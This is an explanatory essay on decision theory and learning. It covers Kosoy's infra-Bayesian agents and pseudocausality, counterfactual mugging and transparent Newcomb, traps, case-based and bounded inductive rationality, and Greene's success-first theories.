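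Demski worried that an ignorant agent would make foolish commitments early and suffer from them forever. Kosoy answered that commitments would have to expire after a finite time, perhaps one the agent chooses. Demski preferred to start from a standard of regret and ask which commitment schemes help an agent meet it. Kosoy also denied that every sophisticated agent must be able to make commitments, because she was not convinced that counterfactual mugging was a "fair" problem. An agent that suspected it lived among such muggers could build a successor that could make commitments.

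### The model that recommends paying

The later infra-Bayesian model, which leaves the prediction open and allows probability to go missing, can express Omega's rule. If the loss is 0 for gaining $10,000 and 1 for losing $100, gaining nothing has a loss of 1 − 100/10,100, or about 0.99. If the agent's response on tails contradicts the prediction, the half of the probability assigned to tails goes missing.

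| Agent's policy | Omega expects payment | Omega expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.99 | 0.99 |

The agent therefore pays. This answers the part of Kosoy's doubt about what a hypothesis can express, but it does not show how an agent would come to believe the hypothesis, because the modeller has written Omega's rule into it.

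However, the agent may not need to establish the rule to learn that paying is a good policy. An online discussion of the theory, *belief functions and decision theory*, describes infra-Bayesian hypotheses as properties that the environment may have. Here, the useful property is that an agent that always pays is guaranteed an average loss of about 0.5 or less. An agent can test this by paying for many rounds. Even if Omega goes by the agent's last response, the guarantee holds in the long run, and paying still earns about $4,950 a round.

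The agent has to evaluate policies to learn this. A trial-and-error learner that averages the reward after each act finds that paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, so it learns to refuse.

### Transparent boxes

Even the infra-Bayesian model fails on some problems. In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. The small box always holds $1,000, and the large one holds $1,000,000 or nothing. A policy must specify what the agent does if it sees a full large box and what it does if it sees an empty one.

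In the empty-box version, Omega leaves the large box empty only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take only the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. Omega then always fills the large box, and the agent collects $1,001,000. The infra-Bayesian model recommends this policy. If Omega left the large box empty anyway, the agent would take only that box, contradicting Omega's prediction that it would take both.

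In the full-box version, Omega fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small box after seeing that the large one is full. According to both CDT and EDT, an agent that sees the $1,000,000 should take the other $1,000 as well. Schwarz agrees that this is the rational choice because it guarantees $1,000 more, although he grants that nearly all one-boxers end up with $1,000,000 and most two-boxers with $1,000.

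For this version, let the loss be 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing.

| If the large box is empty | If it is full | What the agent gets | Actual loss | Worst case in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Take one | Take both | $0 | 1 | 1 |
| Take both | Take one | $1,000,000 | 0 | 0.999 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

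The model ranks the last two policies equally, although one earns a thousand times as much as the other. Suppose the agent would take one box if it saw that the large box was full, but Omega wrongly expects it to take both. Omega therefore leaves the large box empty, and the agent takes both boxes, as Omega expected it to do on seeing an empty box. The false prediction is never tested, so no probability is removed and the agent has to plan for a loss of 0.999. The agent learns to expect an empty box whichever policy it follows.

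### Pseudocausality

The condition that separates the two versions is pseudocausality. It requires that no suboptimal policy differ from some optimal one only after observations that the suboptimal policy makes impossible. To put this in symbols, let S(π) be the set of histories that have a positive probability if the agent follows policy π. Let C(π) be the set of histories in which every act is the one π prescribes, whatever the observations. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π,

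if S(π) ⊆ C(π*), then π is also optimal.

The full-box version has two optimal policies, and both fail this test. One policy takes both boxes if the large box is empty and only the large box if it is full. An agent that always takes both boxes only ever sees the large box empty. Its history therefore fits the optimal policy, yet it gets only $1,000. The other optimal policy fails in the same way when compared with a policy that takes only the large box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. Counterfactual mugging passes because an agent that refuses to pay does so in half of all rounds, which an optimal agent never does.

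The convergence theorem for infra-Bayesian agents requires this condition and endlessly repeated rounds of fixed length. Under these conditions, the smallest achievable loss in the model approaches that in the problem as the discount factor γ approaches 1, so an agent that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the problem.

The proof compares the two losses in both directions. A policy's worst-case loss in the model is at least as large as its real loss, because the worst case ranges over all predictions, including the correct one. For the other direction, suppose the agent follows π* in every round and an adversary picks Omega's predictions to hurt it. If a prediction removes no probability, the resulting histories match those of some policy that fits π*. By pseudocausality, that policy is also optimal, so the prediction does not increase the agent's loss. Any prediction that does increase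 the loss must therefore remove at least a fixed share of the probability. After m such rounds, at most a^m remains, for some a below 1. After a limited number of these rounds, too little probability remains to add much loss, and for a patient agent those rounds count for almost nothing.

In the full-box version, the false prediction loses no probability, so the adversary can repeat it forever.

### When Omega sometimes slips

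A small amount of noise changes this. Suppose Omega also fills the large box with probability ε when it expects the agent to take both. As long as ε is below 0.999, one-boxing on seeing a full box is still the better policy. If Omega wrongly expects an agent with that policy to take both, the large box is still full with probability ε. In that case the agent takes only the large box, which contradicts the prediction.

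In a single round, one-boxing and two-boxing on a full box still tie in the model, because both have a worst-case loss of about 0.999 × (1 − ε). (The scale now runs from $0 to $1,001,000.) Over n rounds, the two-boxer's worst average loss stays the same. If Omega mispredicts the one-boxer every time, the one-boxer's average loss falls to 0.999 × (1 − ε)^n, because each misprediction removes a fraction ε of the remaining probability. The most damaging adversary mispredicts in only some rounds, but those mispredictions also use up probability. With ε at 1%, the one-boxer's worst average loss is about 0.37 over 100 rounds and 0.04 over 1,000, compared with 0.99 for the two-boxer. The one-boxer's worst average eventually approaches its real loss of 0.001.

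The noise helps because an agent that takes both boxes now occasionally sees a full box, so its plan for that case affects what happens to it. Real predictors presumably make mistakes, but the exact full-box version is still relevant because the theorem only describes the limit, and the rarer the mistakes, the longer the agent has to wait. If Omega made a mistake once in a million rounds, an agent would need millions of rounds for the same protection.

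### Should a fair problem be learnable?

Kosoy concludes that we should not expect agents to succeed in problems that violate pseudocausality. In her exchange with Leong, she argued that a learner must discard a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out, and must then act on its remaining hypotheses. Under the rules of the full-box version, an agent that takes both boxes can never see a full box. If such an agent believes those rules and then sees a full box, it has learned that it misunderstood the situation, and it no longer has a reason to give up $1,000 to satisfy a predictor that apparently does not exist. The defender of one-boxing wants the agent to plan for a full box using the hypothesis that seeing one would refute.

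Every theory of rational choice needs some notion of a fair problem. Yudkowsky gave the example of an agent that always picks the alphabetically first option. Someone could design a problem that rewards only such agents, but that would not make everyone else irrational. Kosoy proposes making pseudocausality part of the criterion of fairness because without it we lose learnability.

Her argument seems to support a stricter condition than the theorem's. In the empty-box version, the best policy also sacrifices $1,000 in a situation that never arises, yet that version satisfies the theorem's condition. In a 2025 formulation, Kosoy calls the theorem's condition "stability" and reserves "pseudocausality" for problems in which outcomes do not depend at all on what the agent would do in situations of probability zero. The empty-box version is stable but not pseudocausal in this sense. She defends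 the stricter condition by arguing that an agent is never absolutely certain which problem it faces, so an observation with probability zero should convince it that it is in a different one.

When Leong said he expected more of learning agents, Kosoy answered that there was probably an impossibility theorem, but she did not offer one.

### The case for keeping to the best plan

Defenders of updateless choice think the agent should pay the mugger and take one box when it sees the million. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, an agent following UDT does what it would have committed itself to before making any observations. One of Nesov's readers argued similarly that before the toss, anyone would want to be the sort of person who pays, which means paying when the time comes. Another reader objected that the coin has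 already landed and nothing the agent does now will bring it $10,000.

Demski defends the updateless side in *coherent care* (2026), which builds on Nate Soares's defence of FDT in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017). Demski distinguishes three possible goals for decision theory: advising an agent that already has certain beliefs and options, describing a procedure that we would want to design into an agent, and helping us understand agents as we find them in the world. For the second goal, a designer runs the procedure in every situation that matters to a problem and compares average results. By that standard, agents that pay the mugger do better than agents that refuse.

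Demski also has a fairness condition, which he calls calibration. It is unfair to misdescribe a problem to an agent and then blame it for a bad choice, so the agent's beliefs should match what actually happens when an agent with its procedure faces the problem. He thinks Transparent Newcomb passes, because we can put any procedure into it and work out what Omega does. The smoking problem may fail for CDT, because if all causal agents smoke, one of them cannot consistently believe that its own smoking is a sign of the gene. Kosoy's condition instead requires that the agent could have found out for itself what happens.

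He also appeals to the unity of an agent. The parts of an animal mostly serve common purposes, and good advice to an agent should not set its parts against each other. An agent that refuses to pay the mugger on tails saves $100 there but costs itself $10,000 on heads. This argument is persuasive if the agent still cares about how things would have gone on heads. A causal theorist can deny that it should, since heads did not happen.

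A related concern is reflective consistency. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would not choose to replace its own way of making decisions. A causal agent that expected to meet muggers would not be, because it would rather become an agent that pays. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses several versions of UDT to examine when agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. Kosoy agrees that reflective consistency matters and that agents should partly give up Bayesian updating to get it. She would give up reflective consistency only where keeping it would make learning impossible.

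One drawback of UDT, which Demski acknowledges, is that it needs a prior from which to judge plans, while CDT and EDT can work from the agent's present beliefs. One of Nesov's readers invented an example that shows how much the prior matters. In it, a character called No-mega gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If an agent will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only when p is below about 33%. An updateless agent that meets Omega must use its earlier estimate of p, even though it now knows that it has not met No-mega. Demski says that calibration should be sacrificed only for guarantees about learning, which brings him close to Kosoy on method, though not on transparent Newcomb.

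### A learner for which the boundary moves

Kosoy later corrected part of her argument. She had cited infra-Bayesian physicalism, a related theory of hers in which an agent reasons about which computations the physical world is running, including its own. Her husband Marcus pointed out that she had described the theory wrongly. An agent following it would take one box in a straightforward repeated version of the full-box problem.

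A physicalist agent still departs from UDT in more complicated cases. Suppose the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem. Omega fills the opaque box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed, and the agent is not allowed to randomise. A UDT agent takes one box. A physicalist agent that has pressed A may take both, because it regards the version of itself that pressed B as "not really me" and therefore as unpredictable.

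This correction weakens the case for using pseudocausality as a general test of fairness. If a different kind of agent can handle the full-box version, then infra-Bayesian reinforcement learners may fail there because of their design and not because of a limit on learning itself. Kosoy allows that there may be a criterion weaker than pseudocausality but stronger than the one UDT's defenders have in mind. Until someone proves the impossibility theorem she expects, a critic can reasonably suspect that the line between fair and unfair problems is drawn to match what the favoured agent can solve.

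### Traps

A trap is an act whose harm nobody can undo. In a problem with a trap, experience reveals the rule only when it is too late to use it. Suppose an agent faces a red and a blue button, and only its first press counts. One button, red in world R and blue in world B, gives the agent a reward of 1 in every later round, and the other gives it nothing.

Let p be the probability that the agent presses red first. Leaving aside the first round, its average regret is 1 − p in world R and p in world B. These add up to 1, so the agent's regret is at least one half in at least one of the worlds. A more patient agent does no better, because the loss continues in every later round. No agent can have vanishing regret in both worlds, so no set of hypotheses that contains both is learnable.

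A natural prior will include both worlds. An agent that gives some credence to every environment with a short description has no grounds for leaving out either one, since their descriptions differ by one word. It can still press the button that looks better by its own credences. But if it starts with a credence of 0.9 in world R and is really in world B, where red is the trap, it presses red and never recovers. This is awkward for the view that a belief must be learnable to be meaningful, because "red is the trap" and "blue is the trap" are both easy to understand.

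The theorems depend on assuming that there are no traps, but the real world contains some, such as cliffs and poisons. Another response is to plan for the worst case, as the infra-Bayesian agent did with the slot machine that might cost it 1,000. This helps only if some option is known to be safe. It does not help with the two buttons, because the worst case is equally bad for both.

Kosoy has also proposed delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can hand a decision to an adviser who knows how to avoid traps. In her discussion with Demski, she notes that every algorithm for this setting needs advance information about how patient the agent is. The adviser must also have learned about the traps somehow. For example, people mostly learn which mushrooms are deadly by being told, but that knowledge exists because earlier people ate them.

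## Whether repeated experience bears on a single choice

A person who refuses a deadly mushroom relies on other people's experience in a choice she might get to make only once. Newcomb's problem, as Nozick posed it, is also a single choice, since the agent meets the predictor only once. The main objection to the learning approach is therefore that it addresses a different question. A defender of CDT can accept that one-boxing often earns more over a long series of rounds, just as a shopkeeper earns more by giving honest change and keeping her customers, but this does not settle what to do when there is only one round.

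Kosoy replies that a realistic agent has to get its beliefs about the predictor from evidence, and that repeating the problem is the simplest way to provide that evidence. She also suspects that two-boxing would seem much less sensible if people played every day and won far more money whenever they took one box.

### Evidence and incentives

Repetition gives an agent evidence about what follows each act. It can also give the agent an incentive if today's act changes later rewards. The predictor determines which of the two is relevant.

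Suppose Omega foresees each day's act and ignores earlier days. A trial-and-error learner that cares only about today's reward learns to take one box. Its act does not affect the next round, so repetition gives it evidence but no incentive. A causal agent that knows how Omega works takes both boxes every day, just as it would in a single round. This kind of repetition therefore does not help settle the dispute between the theories.

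Suppose that Omega bases its prediction on what the agent did at their last meeting, so that taking both boxes gains $1,000 today and costs $1,000,000 next time. A causal agent that knows this takes one box as long as a dollar at the next meeting is worth more than a tenth of a cent to it now. If its discount factor is 0.99 per day, this holds if the meetings are less than about 687 days apart, because 0.99⁶⁸⁷ is about 0.001. The agent therefore takes one box if it meets Omega every month, but both boxes if it meets Omega every two years. Its only reason for taking one box is the later reward, which would not exist in a single meeting, so nothing follows about what it should do there. It would also have the same reason if someone had told it the rule instead of letting it learn from experience.

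Such incentives can also disappear if everyone knows which round is the last. Demski points out that the agent then has no later reward to protect and will take both boxes in that round. A predictor that foresees this leaves the last box empty whatever the agent did before, so the agent also has no reason to take only one box in the second-to-last round. The same reasoning can apply to many earlier rounds.

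Repetition may also change what the outcomes are worth. In a comment on repeated dilemmas, Schwarz notes that we can break down preferences over a sequence into preferences over its parts only if they are "separable", meaning that the value of each part does not depend on the others. Separability is fairly plausible for small sums of money but implausible for a choice between water and wine, which depends on what else one is having. A second million is presumably worth less to most people than the first, so the payoffs of a single Newcomb problem may differ in value from those of one round in a series.

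Kosoy's results concern the limit in which the discount factor approaches 1. She chooses this limit because an agent that starts out ignorant needs time to learn, and an agent that barely cares about the future effectively has no time to do so. But a patient agent responds to incentives as well as evidence, so we cannot infer what it should do in a single round just from its eventual one-boxing in a series. The inference is safer for learners that consider only the current reward, or for agents that get their evidence from sources other than earlier rounds of the same game.

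### A predictor weaker than the agent

Demski and Kosoy tried to separate evidence from incentives in their exchange under Finnveden's post by considering a predictor with much less computing power than the agent. The agent could simulate the predictor, find out whether the box was full, and take both boxes either way. But a predictor that predicted this would leave the box empty, so the agent would end up with less money because of its extra computing power.

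Kosoy doubted that every version of this problem is fair. She once joked about a "predictor" that does not respond to the agent at all. It is one line of code that always defects, with a comment explaining that it defects only because it knows the other player will.

Demski and Kosoy disagreed about whether the very impatient agent, which takes both boxes at every meeting, is making a mistake. Demski pointed out that it would commit to one-boxing at the next meeting if the predictor could see the commitment. He compared this to the inconsistency of people who always plan to start saving next month. Kosoy saw no mistake, because a two-boxer gets more utility than a one-boxer under the agent's own discounting.

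If the predictor can study the agent's program before they meet, a predictable one-boxer gains in the first round, so the gain doesn't depend on discounting or later rewards. Kosoy asked how the agent could know that such a predictor was reliable, and also objected that an agent with far more computing power could work out the prediction and do the opposite.

Demski answered that the agent could defeat the prediction but has no reason to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it to. He also explained how practice on smaller problems might teach the agent to one-box. The agent would have the source code of the whole problem, including the predictor's program and the agent's own. It would spend the first part of its thinking time on smaller problems, chosen at random, and try to do well in each one separately. A weak predictor can follow the early steps of the agent's deliberation but not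 the later ones, so the agent may notice that it does better when it decides early and sticks to its decision. Demski accepted that if the agent notices this too late, it should probably take both boxes.

In Kosoy's sketch of how one of her own learners might reach the same result, the predictor sees the agent's state at the start of each round and simulates it. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program that takes too much computation for the predictor to simulate. In that case the predictor might, for example, assume the worst and leave the box empty. The agent can then learn the incomplete hypothesis that the box will be full if it avoids such programs and takes one box. If nobody can exploit the predictor, no other hypothesis guarantees more, so the agent settles on one-boxing. Its prior has to allow that running a program can affect the world, which learners don't usually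 consider.

Kosoy and Demski came to largely agree on what a good agent would do, but they differed on how it would get its experience. Kosoy's sketch again uses literal rounds, so it does not answer the objection about single choices. Demski's agent could succeed the first and only time it faced a problem, but he gave no algorithm that guarantees the practice would work in time.

### Learning from similar cases

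One economic theory of choice allows an agent to learn from problems that only resemble its own. In *Case-Based Decision Theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995) propose that people often judge an act by how it turned out in similar situations. *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, their later book, gives the example of a couple hiring a nanny. The couple cannot list every way each candidate might behave or assign probabilities to them all, but they can ask for references and give more weight to those from families like their own.

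A case consists of a problem q, an act a and a result r. The agent's memory M is the set of cases it knows about, including those in which someone else made the choice. In a new problem p, the agent scores each act by

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r), summed over the cases in M in which someone chose a.

Here s(p, q) is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the new problem and the old one, and u(r) is the utility of the result. An act that appears in no remembered case scores zero.

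The formula adds utilities rather than averaging them, so it can favor a worse act that has been tried more often. In the book's example, one act has paid 1 on each of ten occasions and another has paid 4 on each of two. If every past case has similarity 1 to the new one, the scores are 10 and 8, so the agent picks the act that pays less. To fix this, Gilboa and Schmeidler subtract from each payoff an aspiration level, the payoff the agent regards as satisfactory. If the aspiration level is 2, the scores become 10 × (1 − 2) = −10 and 2 × (4 − 2) = 4, and the agent switches. With a low aspiration level, the agent might stay with a mediocre act forever. The book shows that if the level adjusts in a reasonable way, an agent that faces exactly the same problem repeatedly comes to choose optimally.

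The theory applies directly to a woman who meets Omega once. Suppose she remembers four cases. One friend took one box from Omega and got $1,000,000, and another took both and got $1,000. She has also played twice at a fair, where a stallholder had filled two boxes without predicting anything. The sealed box happened to hold $1,000,000 both times, so she got that amount when she took it alone and $1,001,000 when she took both boxes. Let m be the similarity of her problem to her friends' and f its similarity to the fair. In thousands of dollars, the scores are

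- One box: 1,000m + 1,000f.
- Both boxes: 1m + 1,001f.

One-boxing scores higher whenever 999m is greater than f, so she takes both boxes only if she considers the fair at least 999 times as similar to her problem as her friends' meetings with the same predictor are.

A causal theorist could well defend that judgement on the grounds that the contents were fixed before she chose, both at the fair and in Newcomb's problem, and that nothing else about the two situations matters. The formula cannot be used to decide the question, because it takes the similarities as given. It does show that an agent can have evidence about a choice it has never faced before and will face only once, with no incentive from later rounds. In the basic version of the theory the similarities do not change with experience, though the book also discusses versions in which they do. An agent that had to learn them would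 need a way to discover which features of a problem matter, which is close to the difficulty Kosoy raised about causal models.

Gilboa and Schmeidler regard their case-based theory as a complement to expected utility and recommend it for unfamiliar problems in which the possible states are neither given nor easy to construct. An expected-utility agent starts with a full list of possibilities and learns by crossing some out, while a case-based agent starts with nothing and learns by adding cases. *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty* (Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson, 2020) combines the two approaches in an agent that weighs both remembered cases and theories of how its observations arise.

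### Practising in thought

The cases in that memory all happened to somebody, but Demski suggests that an agent can also learn from problems it has only reasoned about. He had set out the idea in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018). An agent that works through simple problems before harder ones builds up a kind of experience, and the order in which it settles them is their order in "logical time". A game that the agent will physically play only once can therefore come late in a long series of similar games. Demski offers logical time as an informal aid to intuition and discourages attempts to define it formally.

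Logical induction gives the idea some mathematical support. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as it computes more. It works like a market in which simple programs, called traders, bet on claims. The inductor sets its probabilities so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Its probabilities for unproved claims therefore come to reflect patterns among the claims it has already settled. For instance, it could use the outputs of similar programs to estimate what a slow program will output.

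Logical-induction decision theory uses these probabilities in the evidential formula, as Finnveden explains. The agent calculates the expected reward given each act and picks the act with the highest expected reward. It also explores occasionally, so that no act has probability zero.

In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski shows how this can fail in the full-box version of transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. The agent sees a full box only in rounds in which it will take one box, so it becomes certain that it takes one box whenever the large box is full. It never observes what would happen if it took both, so its belief about that depends on the traders it started with, and no observation corrects it. If a rich trader bets that taking both boxes when the large one is full would go very badly, the agent takes one box and prospers. If a rich trader bets that it would go very well, the agent is disposed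 to take both, and it sees a full box only in the rare rounds in which it is about to explore by taking one.

Demski noticed that an agent that knows its own program can calculate the missing data. Even in a round in which the box is empty, it can work out what it would do if it saw a full box. It could then learn that the box was empty in the rounds in which it would have taken both. An ordinary history of acts and observations leaves out these calculated responses, which is why repeated play could not distinguish between two rules for Omega in counterfactual mugging. But Demski had no working algorithm that used the responses in the right way. He has since withdrawn support for the particular direction the essay proposed, though he stands by most of its observations.

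### Hypotheses that must keep their promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer 2023) describes an agent that faces an endless sequence of decision problems, which may all be different. In each round t the agent chooses an act, estimates that the reward will be eₜ, and then receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. It does not have to judge what would have happened if it had acted differently. It aims only at the current round's reward, so although it can learn from earlier rounds, repetition gives it no reason to sacrifice reward now for more later.

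A hypothesis in this theory is not a model of the world. It is a program that recommends an act in each round and promises a reward hₜ for following the recommendation. The agent considers some large set of these programs, such as all those that run within a given time limit. It counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

- It does not overestimate. The average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds has a limit of zero or less as T grows.
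- It gives every hypothesis a fair test. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep trying its recommendations, and the hypothesis must fail. Its record, which is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over the trials, has to fall without limit.

Each condition would be weak without the other. An agent that always estimated zero would never overestimate, but nearly every hypothesis would predict a higher reward, and the agent would have to show that they all fail. Together, the two conditions also rule out the agent that takes a $5 note every day because it wrongly expects nothing from a $10 note. With rewards scaled so that $10 counts as 1, the hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" predicts more than the agent's estimate of 0.5. The agent has to test this hypothesis, and every test yields the predicted reward. The agent must therefore raise its estimate to 1, and since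 it may not overestimate, it must take the $10 in nearly every round.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one from an auction. Each hypothesis has some wealth, and in each round it bids the reward it promises or all its wealth, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent follows that bidder's recommendation, and the bidder collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that even a poor one can eventually bid again. The allowances shrink so that the average total paid per round goes to zero.

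Suppose only two hypotheses bid in a repeated Newcomb problem, each starting with a wealth of 1. The transparent box holds 0.1, the opaque box holds 0.9 or nothing, and the predictor always foresees the choice. One hypothesis recommends taking only the opaque box and promises 0.9. The other recommends taking both boxes and promises 1, the most they could hold together.

| Round | Highest bid | Act | Reward | Change in the winner's wealth, before allowance |
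|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both boxes, 1 | Both | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | One box, 0.9 | One | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | One box, 0.9 | One | 0.9 | 0 |

The two-boxing hypothesis now has to save up its allowance until it can bid more than 0.9. Under one of the paper's schedules, it gets 1/(4n) in round n, so it wins again in round 15 and loses about 0.8. It next wins around rounds 360 and 8,700. Each wait is about 25 times as long as the one before, so the share of rounds in which the agent takes both boxes goes to zero.

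Under the general theorem behind this example, an agent averages a reward of at least L in the long run if some easily identified act guarantees at least L whenever the agent performs it. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that their agents learn to one-box and usually act as EDT recommends in such problems. They add that, to their knowledge, no decision theorist has formally explained how to assign the conditional probabilities that EDT needs in them, which is a version of Kosoy's complaint. Their agent does not need those probabilities, or any model of the predictor, because a hypothesis only has to promise a reward that one-boxing delivers. The predictor can therefore be far too complex for the agent to simulate.

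The theory also covers choices that an agent with unlimited computing power could not make consistently. In one such problem, an agent chooses between a sure 0.5 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program would choose the sure 0.5 on this very problem, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew every mathematical fact, including its own choice, would always want the option it was not about to choose, which is a contradiction. The auction agent learns that the sure option pays 0.5 and that the other option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so it takes the sure option in nearly every round.

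The results give a sensible rule for bets on distant binary digits of π. Nobody knows a quick way to predict these digits, so an option that pays the value of the digit is worth 0.5 on average to an agent with limited time. If the digits are unpredictable in the required sense, the agent learns to prefer a sure 0.6 to the digit and the digit to a sure 0.4. But an agent that considers every hypothesis that runs within some time limit must itself exceed that limit. Otherwise, some hypothesis could always recommend an act the agent was not going to choose and predict a reward of 1 for it, and the agent would never test that prediction.

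In games, two such agents can learn to cooperate even though each looks only at the current round. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, a lone defector gets 3, and a player who defects can be sure of at least 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for almost any pattern of play that gives both players more than they can be sure of, some pair of their agents will come arbitrarily close to it. In their construction, the agents cooperate in most rounds. In a few rounds picked at random, one agent tests hypotheses that predict a higher payoff for it, and the other makes the move that is worst for the agent doing the testing. Whenever an agent tests the hypothesis "defect and get 3", it therefore gets only 1, which counts against the hypothesis.

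This shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it is likely. Both players also get slightly more than 1 if they defect together in 99% of rounds and cooperate in the rest, so other pairs of equally rational agents will settle into that pattern. The construction also makes tests of defection coincide with punishment, which the two conditions do not require.

The theory has some bearing on a choice that occurs only once, because the problems in the sequence may all differ. A hypothesis can recommend one-boxing whenever a reliable predictor is involved, and it can build up a good record on many other problems before the agent meets Nozick's. But the conditions concern only long-run averages, so an agent could satisfy both and still take two boxes in any particular round. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have to behave reasonably only in the limit.

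### Metacognitive agents

Kosoy now also thinks that Demski's idea about logical time is more powerful than she first realised. She conjectures that the core of intelligence consists of learning algorithms, and that even deduction is a skill these algorithms learn because it helps to solve problems. On this view, an agent need not be built around a fixed set of axioms, because it can learn which ones are useful.

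Her framework of metacognitive agents divides learning into a logical part, in which the agent carries out something like thought experiments, and a physical part, in which it acts in the world and observes what happens. The logical part learns how the physical part should learn, including how it should deal with traps. An agent cannot learn by trial and error that a cliff is dangerous, but it can safely make any number of mistakes in its thought experiments. The amount of computing power available for these thought experiments serves as logical time.

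This directly answers the objection about single choices, because conclusions about repeated games might now apply to a game that the agent physically plays once. In a repeated two-player game, Kosoy's infra-Bayesian learners are guaranteed only what each player could secure alone, which she calls disappointing. She claims that under further assumptions they reach outcomes that are Pareto-efficient, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse, and she hopes to transfer this result in particular. She has not written out the full proof, and some of the assumptions concern the learning algorithm and are not yet well understood.

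Kosoy also describes a harder problem that the framework leaves open, in which two agents meet only once and show each other their source code. To use the code, each agent must know what such code does, and a learner would have to learn this from earlier meetings with many different agents. She says she has only vague ideas about how to solve this, though she believes a solution exists. Demski's weak predictor raises the same difficulty, because he gave the agent and the predictor each other's programs and assumed they could read them.

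### What success over many trials shows

Philosophers have a version of this dispute that doesn't involve learning. One-boxers end up richer, so they ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that the two sides are imagining different experiments.

A drug trial varies the treatment and keeps other influences from distorting the result. An experiment on acts varies whether people take one box or two and holds fixed everything their acts cannot affect, including the prediction. Everyone who takes both boxes then gets $1,000 more than they would have got by taking one. An experiment on decision theories varies which theory people use and lets the predictor respond to it. Users of a one-boxing theory then average far more money than users of a two-boxing theory. Both experiments measure causal effects, so on Greene's account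 one can favour one-boxing and still hold that rational choice is about what one brings about.

Greene prefers the second experiment. He thinks it would be strange for rationality to be a handicap like false beliefs, poor abilities or bad luck. If we equalise all of those, the people who tend to do best should be the most rational. A "success-first" theory is one that produces the best average results in such a comparison.

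These theories do not always agree with EDT. In the smoking problem, neither a person's act nor her decision theory affects whether she has the gene. Smoking therefore does better in both experiments, while an evidential agent that cannot detect its own urge abstains. In transparent Newcomb, CDT users and EDT users both tend to end up poor, and a success-first theory recommends taking one box.

Causal theorists standardly reply that the predictor gives money to people it expects to choose irrationally. Rational people therefore get poorer offers, and average winnings don't show which act is better once the offer is fixed. Greene traces this reply to David Lewis and to Gibbard and Harper. He objects to part of it because the predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever theory they follow. The comparison would be rigged only if the predictor limited the reward to followers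 of EDT. He thinks a causal theorist should accept that rational agents end up worse off in this problem.

Causal theorists can accept that one-boxers do better without giving up CDT. Under CDT, it may be rational to acquire a one-boxing disposition before the prediction, so causal theorists expect one-boxers to succeed. They deny only that an act is rational because it comes from a disposition that was worth acquiring. Greene holds that such an act is rational for that reason, at least when we are studying rational decision-making. More trials cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides already agree on how every trial would turn out.

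Greene's trials are also hypothetical, and he assumes that the agents' beliefs match the objective chances. He needs an assumption like this because Nozick says only that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor, and confidence in an unreliable predictor would not make the agent rich. A learning agent would have to acquire accurate beliefs for itself. Greene's comparison therefore bears on which decisions to call rational once an agent knows its situation, but he does not explain how the agent could come to know it.

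The timing of the prediction causes a further difficulty for Greene. If the predictor made its guess before the agent was born, the agent's decision theory cannot have influenced the guess, and an experiment that gives agents different theories after that point will favour taking both boxes. Greene says that such a case would test whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's own rationality. He suggests that functional decision theory might avoid the problem, because it evaluates choices by what follows from the output of the agent's decision procedure rather than by what the agent can still cause. That would again raise the question of how an agent could learn which predictions depend on that output.
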